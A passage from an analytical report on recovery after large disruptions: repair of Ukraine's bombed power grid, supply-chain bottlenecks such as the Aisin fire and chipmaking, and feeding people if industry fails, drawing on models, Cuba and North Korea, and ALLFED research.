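The last two figures are not strictly comparable with the others, because the ministry forecast total generating capacity, while the January figure is what the system could supply each day. The whole series is also uncertain, because Ukraine restricts official data on its grid. *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine* (Carr, Meissner and Mikhnych, 2025) therefore relies largely on news reports and social media, and warns that the state of the generators, lines and transformers is unclear. Ukraine also cannot restore some of the lost capacity for now, because Russia occupies the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant,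 which had a capacity of nearly 6 GW.

Russia has used detailed knowledge of the grid inherited from Soviet times to target substations that connect major power stations. Ukraine needs replacement transformers built for Soviet voltages, but repeated attacks are depleting the world's supply. Lithuania no longer needed two of its large transformers after joining the western European grid in 2025, and sent them to Ukraine, where they fitted immediately. Much of the other donated equipment needed extra engineering work before use.

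Repairs made good progress between winters, and from June to September 2025 Ukraine exported more electricity than it imported. But in early September, 19 drones badly damaged the Trypilska power plant near Kyiv, which workers had recently rebuilt after its destruction in spring 2024. Over the following winter, attacks damaged or destroyed about 9 GW of capacity, more than half of what had been available. By mid-March 2026, helped by milder weather, the country again had days without restrictions on household power.

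Ukraine's government planned to repair 4 GW before the next winter and to add 1.5 GW of small plants. In June, Maxim Timchenko, the head of DTEK, the country's largest private energy company, expected the system to be better prepared for winter (Kyiv Post, 2026, *Ukraine’s Energy Infrastructure Better Prepared for Winter, DTEK CEO Says*). By 1 September the regions had completed only 47 percent of their plans to protect heat, water and power (Helme, 2026, *Russia keeps striking Ukraine’s energy system*). That month a former head of the grid operator, Ukrenergo, said that Ukraine could generate only 60 percent of the electricity it needed (Бондаренко, 2026, *Произвести можно 60 % от потребности*).

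In November, Timchenko was much gloomier. Many of the stations Russia had hit in recent weeks would stay offline until at least summer 2027, and some for longer, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer* (2026). Russia had attacked one station with dozens of drones, 25 cruise missiles and six or seven ballistic missiles, and had used twice as many ballistic missiles as in previous years.

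Recovery depends partly on the type of weapon used. Most attack drones carry too little explosive to destroy a large plant, and Ukraine shoots down most drones and cruise missiles. Only Patriot interceptors can stop ballistic missiles, and the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve reports a serious shortage of these interceptors. How long a blackout lasts in Ukraine therefore depends partly on how many interceptors its allies can spare.

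### Repair under continued attack

A simple model shows why years of hard work may not bring the system back to its old level. Let C0 be the capacity before the war and C the capacity now. Each year, crews repair a share r of whatever is missing, and attacks destroy an amount a:

change in capacity per year = r × (C0 − C) − a

Capacity stops changing when the repairs equal the losses, so that r × (C0 − C) = a. It then settles at

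C = C0 − a/r

As an illustration, if C0 is 38 GW, crews repair a quarter of the missing capacity each year (r = 0.25) and attacks destroy 5 GW a year (a = 5), capacity settles at 18 GW. The missing capacity is then a/r = 20 GW, so crews repair 5 GW a year, as much as attacks destroy. The 18 GW would just meet Ukraine's demand on a very cold day, with nothing in reserve.

| Share of missing capacity repaired per year | 2.5 GW destroyed per year | 5 GW destroyed per year | 9 GW destroyed per year |
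|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 18 GW | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 28 GW | 18 GW | 2 GW |
| 50% | 33 GW | 28 GW | 20 GW |

Halving the rate of destruction helps as much as doubling the rate of repair, because only the ratio between them, a/r, matters. A grid company can therefore compare air defence directly with extra crews and spare parts. The IEA considers air defence the best protection for Ukraine's energy system, and in November 2025 the Ukrainian government allowed energy companies to set up their own air defence units.

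In the model, the missing 20 GW would shrink by a quarter each year after the attacks stop, and capacity would take almost six years to reach 90 percent of its old level. Subtracting the occupied nuclear plant from C0 lowers the level at which capacity settles while attacks continue from 18 GW to about 12 GW.

Ukraine's recent numbers are worse than the example. If 17.6 GW was available before the winter and attacks took out 9 GW, about 29 GW of the prewar capacity was missing by spring, and the planned repair of 4 GW is about a seventh of that. With 9 GW destroyed every year, the formula would give zero. That is too pessimistic, partly because some of the 9 GW was only lightly damaged and crews restored it within weeks. Attackers also run out of easy targets as capacity falls, so it may be more realistic to assume that they destroy a share s of what remains. Capacity then settles at

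C = C0 × r / (r + s)

If attacks destroyed half of the remaining capacity each year and crews repaired a seventh of what was missing, capacity would settle at about 8 GW. Russia has also not bombed the nuclear plants as it has bombed other power plants, so Ukraine keeps a minimum supply as long as the lines to them work.

In other ways the model is too optimistic, because it treats repair and destruction as independent. In DTEK's experience, constant strikes and air-raid alerts considerably slow the repair of power stations (Бережна 2026, *Ми боремося за виживання людей та всієї країни взимку*). Crews also use up their spare parts, so r tends to fall over time. Attackers can also time their strikes. OSW warned in spring 2026 that Russia might hold back and then hit repaired plants in the autumn, when it would be too late to fix them before winter. This would leave far more people cold without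 changing the yearly average.

### Preparations and the evidence for them

Spare transformers are the most obvious preparation, since they can cut the time to replace a lost unit from years to weeks or months. They are expensive and may sit unused for decades, so it makes sense for companies to share them. A shared stock of ten could replace one lost unit at each of ten companies, or all ten units lost by a single company. Sharing works only if the spares fit, which is partly why Austria's grid operator has reduced its large transformers to four standard designs. A shared stock is less useful if an attack hits every company at once. It also needs a safe location, and the IEA suggests keeping some of Ukraine's stock in neighbouring countries.

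Small, scattered power plants are harder to destroy than large ones. An attacker can disable a 1 GW station with a few accurate missiles, but would have to hit 100 sites to remove the same capacity in 10 MW plants. According to the IEA, Russian attacks have damaged or destroyed more than half of Ukraine's centralised capacity and only 7 percent of its distributed capacity. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of small plants. Russia aims at large plants because they matter most, and many of the small ones are too new to have faced several winters of attacks. Russia would attack small plants more if Ukraine depended on them.

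The larger difficulty is building enough solar and battery capacity. Ukraine has added an estimated 1.5 GW of rooftop solar panels since the invasion, but they produce little in winter and nothing after dark. DTEK and the American firm Fluence built a 200 MW battery system on six sites in six months. Fully charged, it holds 400 MWh, enough to power 600,000 homes for two hours but equal to only about three and a half minutes of the 7 GW shortfall of January 2026. Batteries are most valuable for keeping the grid stable and restarting it. Бондаренко (2026) reports in *Рекорды есть, стабильности нет* that by November 2026 Ukraine had increased the share of renewables in its generation by 16 percent, which was not enough for the winter, and that a former head of Ukrenergo called the programme a failure in practice.

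The IEA's comparison of Kharkiv with Kyiv gives only weak support for decentralised heating. Kharkiv is close to the front but had installed heat pumps, small heat-and-power units and mobile boilers. The IEA judges that it was better prepared in January 2026 than Kyiv, where more than 5,500 apartment buildings lost their heating. However, Kyiv was a bigger target, and OSW lists Kharkiv among the cities where Russia seriously disrupted district heating that same winter.

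The evidence for imports is stronger. Ukraine connected its grid to continental Europe's in March 2022, weeks after the invasion, and in the winter of 2025/26 imports covered about 20 percent of its electricity use. No new domestic source could have provided that much in the time. But the lines can carry at most 2.45 GW, and damage inside Ukraine can stop the power from reaching the east. Nearly half of the imports in February came from Hungary, which threatened to cut them off during a dispute over Russian oil but did not. Imports also depend on neighbouring countries still having power.

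Concrete and sandbags help against near misses. In tests in Ukraine, basic barriers cut the damage from indirect hits by about half. Shelters that can survive a direct missile strike are slow and costly to add to an existing plant, so Ukraine has built few. Yurii Boiko of Ukrenergo warned in October 2026 that concrete shelters do not guarantee protection (Куриленко, 2026, *Юрій Бойко з "Укренерго" про дефіцит генерації, мільярдні борги, відповідь ворогу*).

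Skilled crews may be the best value. Ukrainian companies had kept many of their own engineers instead of hiring contractors, and the IEA credits this with repairs that sometimes outpaced the destruction. Skilled crews also make it possible to run substations by hand, which requires staff who live nearby, know the switches, and have radios and paper diagrams that work without the computer network. Many modern grids have few such people, and some newer equipment has no practical manual controls. Companies also need to rehearse manual operation regularly, because staff who never practise are likely to be slow when they have to do it.

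Some useful preparations are mainly legal and administrative. Ukraine had to change its laws during the war to speed up emergency purchases and the connection of small generators. Its martial law also freed companies from reporting energy statistics, so for more than three years nobody had detailed figures on energy use by industry, services and households, which made rebuilding harder to plan. The IEA recommends settling such rules in advance, including how far engineers may depart from normal standards to make a donated transformer fit.

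## Replacing equipment that few firms make

A factory with power, workers and willing suppliers can still stand idle for lack of one part. It can soon replace a part that hundreds of firms make, but some parts and machines come from only one or two firms, so a fire or an attack at one site can stop factories far away. Few firms make large power transformers, and buyers wait a long time for them. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from a single company. The damage from such a loss depends on how well industry can manage without the missing item, which economists have debated since the Second World War.

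### Two rules for a missing part

Suppose a factory builds 100 cars a day. The parts for each car cost 1 million yen, including 1,000 yen for a brake valve. One day the supply of valves drops from 100 to 10. Under one rule, the scarcest input sets output:

cars built = min(valves, sets of all other parts) = min(10, 100) = 10

The valves are the bottleneck, and 90 sets of other parts pile up unused. Economists call this a Leontief production function, after the economist Wassily Leontief. Under the opposite rule, any input can replace any other, and each counts only for its share of the cost. The valves make up 0.1 percent of the cost and 90 percent of them are missing, so

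cars built = 100 × (1 − 0.001 × 0.9) = 99.9

The second rule is clearly wrong for brakes, but the first is wrong for many other inputs. *In and out of lockdown* (2021), a study of the pandemic economy, uses ratings from analysts at the data firm IHS Markit, who judged which inputs each industry could do without for a while. They rated almost half of the inputs to wholesale and retail trade as important but not critical, since a shop can still sell goods when several of its usual supplies are missing. The scarcest-input rule would greatly exaggerate the damage to such an industry. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021) therefore treats the two rules as upper and lower bounds on how far a loss spreads. Its main version assumes that factories can't do without physical inputs but lose only a little output when they lack services.

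### How losses spread after the 2011 earthquake

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck north-east Japan and caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. The four worst-hit prefectures accounted for only 4.6 percent of Japan's output. Their factories and mines at first produced over 40 percent less than a year earlier. That alone would have reduced national industrial output by roughly 2 percent, but it was down 13.4 percent in April.

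In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the loss spread from firm to firm. They mapped the links between hundreds of thousands of firms using data from a Japanese credit-reporting agency, which had asked firms to name their main suppliers and customers. They identified 20,861 firms in the disaster area and counted the steps from these to every other firm. A direct customer was one step away, that customer's customers were two, and so on, with suppliers counted the same way. They then compared each group's sales growth over the following year with that of similar firms at least five steps away, leaving out all firms based in the four prefectures.

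| Steps from a firm in the disaster area | Loss of sales growth, customers' side | Loss of sales growth, suppliers' side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 2 | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 3 | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 2.1 points | 1.0 points |

These groups had grown at about the same rate as the comparison firms in the year before the earthquake. The losses were similar in western Japan, which has a separate grid and had no power shortage that year, so blackouts can't explain them. Shuffling the links at random made the effect disappear. Among firms with only one plant, direct customers and suppliers lost 2.3 points, so some of the larger firms had probably lost plants of their own in the region.

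A firm that stopped completely for two weeks and then carried on as usual would lose about 3.8 percent of its yearly sales. The figures therefore can't show whether most firms slowed a little or some stopped entirely.

Carvalho and colleagues estimate, using a model of the whole economy, that the disaster reduced Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. Without links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the loss would have been 0.21 points. Supply chains therefore more than doubled the loss, but it was still small, and a year later Japanese industry was growing at its old rate.

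The same model can't show what happens when an irreplaceable firm fails, because it assumes that every supplier is equally easy to replace. It predicts that an earthquake in Japan's industrial heartland that hits 4.6 times as many firms would cause a loss 4.6 times as large, or 2.17 points. The authors acknowledge that the loss could be far bigger if one of those firms were a bottleneck.

Other evidence suggests that specialised inputs are much harder to replace than generic ones. *Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains* (2025) cites a study of American firms whose foreign suppliers had been flooded. In the month after the flood, shipments of inputs that few suppliers in the world could make fell by 73 percent, while shipments of generic inputs hardly changed because buyers switched suppliers. Shortages of specialised inputs also cause losses across borders. *Agent-Based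 Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) simulates the effects of a similar earthquake on today's car industry and finds disrupted firms in 31 countries.

### A chip plant that took months to restart

Chips were among the hardest parts to replace after the 2011 earthquake. Renesas was a major supplier of chips to carmakers. The earthquake badly damaged its plant at Naka, north of Tokyo, and a nearby electrical substation, leaving the plant short of power. Engineers found that the building, its clean room and the production equipment were still usable, so they had to repair the plant rather than build a new one.

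The company first aimed to restart part of the plant in July. More than 2,000 workers from other companies came to help, according to the electronics news site Evertiq (2011), and test production began on 23 April. In June, Renesas (2011) reported that mass production had resumed in the first week of the month, 12 weeks after the earthquake. But it expected shipments to return to their old level only at the end of September, even with its other factories and outside chipmakers filling part of the gap. A wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made, takes months to pass through a plant, so deliveries lag well behind the restart.

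### Seventy firms and a brake valve

Toyota faced a similar problem in 1997 and solved it much faster. Early on 1 February, a fire at its supplier Aisin Seiki destroyed the production lines for a brake valve used in nearly every Toyota. Aisin made 32,500 valves a day for Toyota and other carmakers, and Toyota had only two or three days' worth in stock. By 4 February almost all the Toyota group's assembly plants had closed. Aisin had made the valves on special-purpose machines, and ordering new ones could take months.

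*Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997) describes what happened next, based on interviews with the firms. Aisin sent its drawings to other companies, and about 70 of them made valves on general-purpose machines. Most had never made this part, and one normally made sewing machines. About 150 other firms helped indirectly, including 70 machine-tool makers that gathered every machine they could find, even showroom models and machines promised to other customers. Some workshops made their own drills. The first replacement valves were ready within three days of the fire, and by 10 February Toyota's group was building 13,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day. A week later it was back to its planned 15,500.

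Most of these valves came from machines that were badly suited to the job. Two of the larger suppliers made about 40 valves a day on each machine. At that rate, replacing Aisin's lines took around 800 machines. Japan had them because the fire had not touched its huge engineering industry, and firms could free machines by postponing other work or handing it over.

The valve was also fairly easy to copy. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire*, it was a mature product, and Aisin's technology was neither especially advanced nor proprietary. Finally, the helpers started work before agreeing on payment. They expected to keep doing business with Toyota for years, whereas many former Soviet firms in the 1990s could not count on their partners surviving. Aisin later paid their costs, and Toyota gave its main suppliers a bonus totaling more than 15 billion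 yen.

### Ball bearings and Olson's argument

In 1943 American planners thought ball bearings were a bottleneck in the German war economy, because tanks, aircraft and most other machines contain them. Factories around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply, and bombers began attacking them in August. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) puts Schweinfurt's September output at 35 percent of its earlier level. If the other German factories kept up their normal output, Germany still had 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5, or about two thirds, of its usual supply. Under the scarcest-input rule, output of everything that needed bearings should have fallen by up to a third. The Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

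The American economist Mancur Olson explained why in 1962. As Mark Harrison recounts in a VoxEU column, German engineers had used ball bearings in many places where simpler plain bearings would do. They switched to plain bearings there and saved the ball bearings for uses that needed them, while the government rebuilt capacity at scattered sites. Olson concluded that planners were mistaken to look for "essential" goods, because people can give up many uses of even a vital good. He extended the argument to Britain, which lost about half of its food imports during the war but kept up the calories each person ate.

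However, Olson thought the argument held mainly for rich economies that lost only part of their supply, and he cited German fuel as a case where substitution failed. Germany had built synthetic oil plants to replace imports, but in August 1944 it lost access to Romanian oil while bombers were wrecking the plants. By December, the German army's offensive in the Ardennes depended on capturing Allied fuel.

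Adapting also used a lot of material and reduced output. Harrison and Voth (2025) report in *War of attrition* that Germany moved 4,100 factories in the year to November 1944, using more than 70 percent of its available construction materials. By German estimates, this dispersal prevented the industry from building up to half of the Messerschmitt fighters it could have built between mid-1943 and early 1944. The ball-bearing case is therefore good evidence that a large industrial economy can work around a partial loss of supply, but weaker evidence that it can do so without using many resources and losing output, or that it could work around the loss of almost the whole supply.

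### Substitution takes time

The disagreement between the two rules shrinks once time comes into it. Economists often use a formula that covers both rules and everything between them:

output left = [a × x^((e − 1)/e) + (1 − a)]^(e/(e − 1))

Here x is the share of the input that still arrives, a is its normal share of the cost, and e measures how easily firms can replace it. The formula gives the scarcest-input rule when e is near zero and free replacement when e is very large.

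Carvalho and colleagues compare estimates of e from three studies, including their own. The table applies these estimates to an invented case in which the supply of an input that makes up a tenth of a firm's costs drops to a tenth of its normal level.

| Time firms have to adjust | Estimated e | Output left |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.20–0.62 | 18–64% |
| One year | 1.18 | 82% |
| Seven years | 4.7–8 | about 90% |

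The studies cover different countries and kinds of input, so the exact percentages mean little. The pattern is plausible, though, because a factory is stuck with its existing designs and machines in the first weeks but can later redesign the product or find another supplier. The Aisin recovery was unusually fast by this standard. Since e is an average, it doesn't show the few inputs that firms still can't replace after several years.

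### Chips and the machines that make them

Chipmaking has more such inputs than most industries. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), citing the OECD, reports that making chips can take more than 1,000 steps and, for some chips, up to 500 specialised chemicals. Printing the patterns on the most advanced chips requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

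Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent, to compare supplier concentration at each stage. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score.

| Market | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
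|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | 10,000 | 1 |
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips (by country) | about 9,800 | 1 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

American regulators call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Akimitsu points out that each of the concentrated inputs is a small part of the final product's cost, so even a large price rise matters little, but losing the input entirely can stop production. Some of this concentration would be easier to undo than the rest. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of processing common aluminium ores, so other countries could produce it if they built the plants.

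A new chip plant takes much longer. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) puts the cost of one advanced plant at more than 10 billion dollars. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production in late 2024. In early 2025 it said the plant's yield, the share of chips that work, was comparable to that of its plants in Taiwan. It had sent experienced staff from Taiwan to help, and every equipment maker was still in business. Without such staff and suppliers, reaching a normal yield would probably take far longer. If making a chip takes 1,000 steps and each step ruins one chip in a thousand, only 37 percent of the chips work at the end (0.999^1000). Cutting failures at each step to one in ten thousand raises the yield to 90 percent.

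Olson's argument still applies to some extent. If ASML's factory burned down, the lithography machines already in chip plants would keep running for as long as someone could maintain them. Older kinds of chip don't need these machines and are good enough for most pumps, cars and factory controllers. A government could also divert advanced chips from new phones and data centres to more urgent uses.

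But a chip is harder to replace than a ball bearing. Engineers design each chip for a particular manufacturing process, so moving it to another plant can mean redesigning and retesting it. A machine's software may also run only on the original chip. Losing ASML would therefore hold back the newest computers for years but leave most industry running. Losing many older chip plants at once would do more harm to carmakers and equipment makers, as the Naka shutdown suggests.

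### Machines that make machines

Factories need machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, to make new machine tools. Chip plants need equipment that contains chips, and modern machine tools need chips too. This circular dependence is normally harmless because the stock of machines is large and only a small part of it is used to make more.

A simple model shows when the circle becomes a serious problem. Let b be the number of new machine tools that one machine tool can make in a year, s the share of machine tools assigned to this work, and w the share that wear out each year. The stock then grows at a yearly rate of

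g = s × b − w

Suppose each tool could make half a new one per year (b = 0.5), a tenth of tools wear out each year (w = 0.1), and a disaster has left a tenth of the old stock.

| Share of tools making new tools | Growth per year | Years to regain the old stock |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 7 |
| 50% | 15% | 16 |
| 30% | 5% | 47 |
| 20% | 0% | never |

The first row is unrealistic, since people would also need tractors, pumps and spare parts in the meantime. Below a certain share, the surviving machines only replace what wears out, so a country must import machines or make its old ones last longer. Halving wear to 5 percent a year would raise growth in the bottom row to 5 percent.

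Second-hand machines speed recovery by giving industry more equipment to start with. At 15 percent annual growth, starting with twice as many usable machines shortens recovery by about five years. Germany's single-shift factories had idle machinery in 1943, and the Strategic Bombing Survey found that firms could fairly easily use it to replace what the bombs destroyed. Aisin's helpers used showroom models in much the same way. Such reserves are largest when only part of an industry is destroyed, because an attack that ruined machines everywhere would also ruin many of the spares.

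Older designs can avoid the circular dependency for machine tools. A hand-controlled lathe needs no chips, and skilled machinists can use a worn one to make parts for a better one, if any still know how. This would be slow. Even Toyota's own workshops, with excellent staff, at first took more than two minutes to make each brake valve on general-purpose machines.

Making chips requires machines that contain chips, but this circular dependency is probably easier to solve than it looks. A plant's machines contain only a tiny fraction of the chips it makes, so a modest stockpile, or chips salvaged from other equipment, could supply the first new machines. The optics, pure chemicals and wafers would be harder to replace, because a country with no suppliers would have to build several industries at once. It could make older types of chip with less demanding equipment, but it would still need clean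 rooms and pure materials.

Stocks of finished parts are useful if they last longer than the interruption. In 1997 Isuzu had five days' worth of the brake valves and Suzuki three or four, and neither had to stop, though both could also switch to models that used other valves. Toyota had only a day or two less in stock, and its plants closed. None of the firms that Nishiguchi and Beaudet interviewed planned to stop running on low stocks, because a car has more than 30,000 parts and storing extra of each would cost too much. To keep producing through the Naka shutdown, a carmaker would have needed several months' supply of the right chips. It makes more sense to store only the parts that are hard to replace and small enough to keep, such as the control chips for power stations, water pumps and machine tools. Each operator would have to choose its own, since a chip for one controller usually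 won't work in another.

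## Feeding people when industry fails

Mill expected a devastated country to recover quickly only if its people survived and had enough food to keep working. A long industrial breakdown threatens both. Most machines still work after two idle years, but people die after a couple of months without food, and population losses last longer than other war damage. Hunger also slows rebuilding well before it kills. In occupied Germany, workers spent part of each week looking for food instead of working.

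### How farms depend on industry

Crops need nitrogen, and most farms get it from factories that combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually from natural gas. Without gas and electricity, these factories stop. Tractors, harvesters and lorries need diesel, and refineries need electricity to make it. Farms also depend on chemical plants for pesticides. Electric and diesel pumps supply much of the world's irrigation water, and the 20 percent of cropland that is irrigated produces about 40 percent of the world's food.

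These links fail at different speeds, starting with cold storage. According to Modern Farmer's *Is Your Refrigerator Running?* (2014), 70 percent of American food is refrigerated at some point on its way to the table, and unrefrigerated meat, fish and milk become unsafe within about two hours. Dry grain keeps for months or years without power, but people still need fuel to move it and mills to grind it. A fertiliser shortage doesn't reduce the food supply until the next harvest.

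Fertiliser supply can suffer even when no factory is damaged. According to *Four ways to build a food system that can withstand collapse* (Otchere, 2026), the conflict in the Middle East raised energy and fertiliser prices in 2026, and with them the risk of food insecurity worldwide.

### A model of harvests without industry

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how far harvests would fall if the whole world lost its electricity and industry. They studied wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which provide 57 percent of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into cells roughly 10 kilometres wide and compared places that use many industrial inputs with places that use few, allowing for climate and soil. Their equation has the form

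ln(expected yield) = b0 + b1 × nitrogen + b2 × pesticides + b3 × irrigated share + b4 × machinery + climate and soil terms

Because the left side of the equation is a logarithm, the effects multiply. For wheat, going from the heaviest nitrogen use in the data to the lightest cuts the yield by 45 percent, and the same change in pesticides cuts it by 39 percent. A field that lost both would keep 0.55 × 0.61, or about a third, of its yield. The average loss is smaller because most fields use much less than the maximum.

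The model then replaces today's inputs with what would be left after the catastrophe. In the first year, farmers use up existing stocks. The world holds about 147 million tonnes of diesel above ground, and farms use 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, so the diesel would last them about 16 months if nobody else used any. Leftover nitrogen fertiliser covers about 12 percent of a normal year's use. Irrigation with powered pumps stops at once, and people slaughter most of their livestock for food.

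In the model, farmers have no fuel, fertiliser or pesticides from the second year, and their only nitrogen comes from the manure of working cattle. The model assumes one animal for every five hectares, producing 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year, or 8 kilograms per hectare. Intensive wheat farms often apply more than 100 kilograms per hectare.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks run out |
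|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

Soybeans do well at first because they take nitrogen from the air, but their yields fall sharply when the machines stop. North America and Oceania lose the most on average, almost 48 percent of their yields once stocks run out, though parts of Central Europe lose up to 75 percent. Africa loses about 26 percent on average because many of its farmers use few industrial inputs today, but their yields are already low, so they would have little to spare.

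The true losses would probably be larger. The model leaves out seed supply, although most maize grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year. It also assumes that farmers know how to work without machines, that they have enough trained cattle and hand tools, and that fuel and fertiliser can still reach them. It overestimates yields in places where they are very low, which most resemble farms without industry. It predicts that rice would yield over 10 percent more without pesticides, probably because of flaws in the data. An earlier estimate of the loss, based on yields before industrial farming, was 60 percent.

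*Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas* (Ahvo, Heino and colleagues, 2023) used a different statistical method on 12 crops and also found that the most productive regions would lose the most. Halving all the inputs studied would cut world maize production by up to 26 percent and wheat by up to 21 percent. German wheat would fall by 48 percent. Fertiliser mattered most and pesticides little. Both models estimate a farm's yield without inputs by looking at farms elsewhere that already use few, so neither can show what happens when a farmer loses them suddenly.

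### Cuba and North Korea

Cuba and North Korea ran industrialised farms on cheap Soviet oil and other subsidised goods, and suddenly lost most of this support when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Before then, North Korea had one of the most mechanised farming systems in Asia and used fertiliser at one of the highest rates in the world, according to *Mother Earth's Triple Whammy*.

The figures below are rough. The oil figures come from two blog posts, Polizeros' *How Cuba survived a huge oil shock* (2005) and Habrador's *Why did Cuba survive peak oil and North Korea didn't?* (2013), which warns that many numbers for North Korea are estimates. The other figures are commonly cited estimates for the 1990s.

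| | Cuba | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in oil supply | About 50% | About 80% of imports |
| Fall in fertiliser | About three quarters of imports | About three quarters of use |
| Harvest | Sugar roughly halved | Grain roughly halved |
| Deaths from famine | No mass famine | About 600,000 to 1 million |

In Cuba, average food intake fell by about a third, to under 1,900 calories a day in 1993, and about 50,000 people developed nerve damage linked to poor diet. In North Korea, the famine killed roughly 3 to 5 percent of the population.

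Part of the difference was luck. North Korea lost more of its oil and has one short growing season and severe winters. CounterVortex's *North Korea & Cuba Face the Post-Petrol Future* points out that people in Cuba's climate can survive on rations that would kill them in a North Korean winter, but it considers policy more important. North Korea tried to farm as before for as long as it could, while Cuba broke up large state farms, often giving farmers long-term rights to their land, and moved towards small farms that needed fewer inputs. Cuba also kept its rationing system working, but rations stopped reaching much of North Korea's industrial north-east, where hunger was especially severe.

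Floods and droughts explain only 15 to 20 percent of North Korea's food shortage, according to a 1999 report from the United States Institute of Peace, which attributes the rest to collective farming. The report probably overstates the effect of collective farming, because it doesn't separate out the loss of fuel and fertiliser, which collective farms depended on heavily. The country also lost food after the harvest to rot, rats and insects. UN agencies raised their estimate of these losses from zero in 1995 to 15 percent in 1998. On a harvest of 4 million tonnes, that would be 600,000 tonnes, enough grain to feed more than 2.5 million people for a year.

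Cuba and North Korea differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much each cause contributed. It also overstates what Cuba's small farms achieved, because the country still imported much of its food. North Korea received large amounts of food aid from 1995. After a global collapse, neither country could have relied on food from abroad. North Korea's harvest fell about as far as the model predicts for a world with no inputs, although its farmers still had some fuel and fertiliser. Even allowing for the floods, this is another reason to suspect that the model is too optimistic.

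### Foods and farming without industry

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit, studies how to feed everyone after a global catastrophe. Several of its researchers worked on the Moersdorf model. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, an ALLFED review by García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025), recommends giving people the crops that now feed animals and make fuel. Animal feed takes 36 percent of the calories in the world's crops, and biofuels and other uses take 9 percent. Chickens need about 8 calories of feed for each calorie of food they produce, and cattle need more than 30. If people ate all the crops, the calories available to them would rise by about 70 percent.

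People can offset much of a fall in harvests by eating the whole crop. Today's harvest contains 1.7 times the calories people eat, so if it fell by 48 percent, people who ate all of it would still get 0.52 × 1.7, or 88 percent, of today's calories. The world's food stocks would last about six months if nobody grew anything, so they could fill the remaining 12 percent gap for about 6 / 0.12 = 50 months.

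| Fall in harvests | Calories if people eat all crops (today = 100%) | How long stocks fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 110% | No gap |
| 48% | 88% | 50 months |
| 60% | 68% | 19 months |
| 75% | 43% | 10 months |

If animals and biofuels kept their present share, a 48 percent fall would exhaust the stocks in about a year. The table assumes that the world shares its food perfectly and that working animals live on straw and grass. But people could manage on less than today's supply, since households, shops and restaurants waste 19 percent of the food produced.

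ALLFED also studies ways to produce more food without industry. Cattle can turn grass and straw into milk, and people can extract protein from leaves with simple equipment. Seaweed needs no fertiliser or farmland. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016), an early ALLFED study, concluded that such methods could feed everyone several times over. This is best read as an upper limit, because most of these foods have never supplied more than a small share of anyone's diet, and production would have to expand before food stocks ran out.

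Some of the supporting technology has been used at scale. Farmers in many countries still plough with oxen, and during the Second World War hundreds of thousands of European vehicles ran on wood gas, which is made by heating wood with little air. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (Garcia, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of how modified cars could generate electricity from this gas, and another showing that a household oven can be turned into a wood-burning stove.

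Nobody has tested how quickly millions of people could switch to these methods. García Martínez and colleagues call for trials of whether Holsteins, the most common dairy cows, can live on crop residues and still give useful amounts of milk. They also want tests of how fast farmers can change to unfamiliar crops and how fast the meat industry can stop breeding animals. The global food totals come only from models. ALLFED had to halve its budget in 2025 because it was short of money, which makes such trials less likely.

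### What preparation could achieve

Larger grain stocks are the simplest preparation, and the table shows that they are most useful if people also stop feeding grain to animals. If harvests fell 60 percent, doubling the stocks would extend the food supply from 19 months to 38. But governments would have to buy an extra half year of the world's food, which could push up prices and make poor people hungrier now. Buying slowly in good harvest years would reduce this harm.

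Changing biofuel rules costs much less. The maize that the United States turned into fuel in 2022 contained enough calories for about 600 million people, and American law requires fuel companies to use biofuels even when harvests are poor. ALLFED is campaigning for a rule that would automatically pause biofuel production in a food crisis. Governments could also prepare paper ration lists, since rationing helped Britain feed its people during the Second World War.

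Farmers can make some fertiliser locally by growing beans or clover, which add nitrogen to the soil, and by collecting manure. They can also use human urine. An adult's urine contains roughly 4 kilograms of nitrogen a year, so two people produce as much as cattle provide per hectare in the model. Transport would limit its use, because most people live far from the fields.

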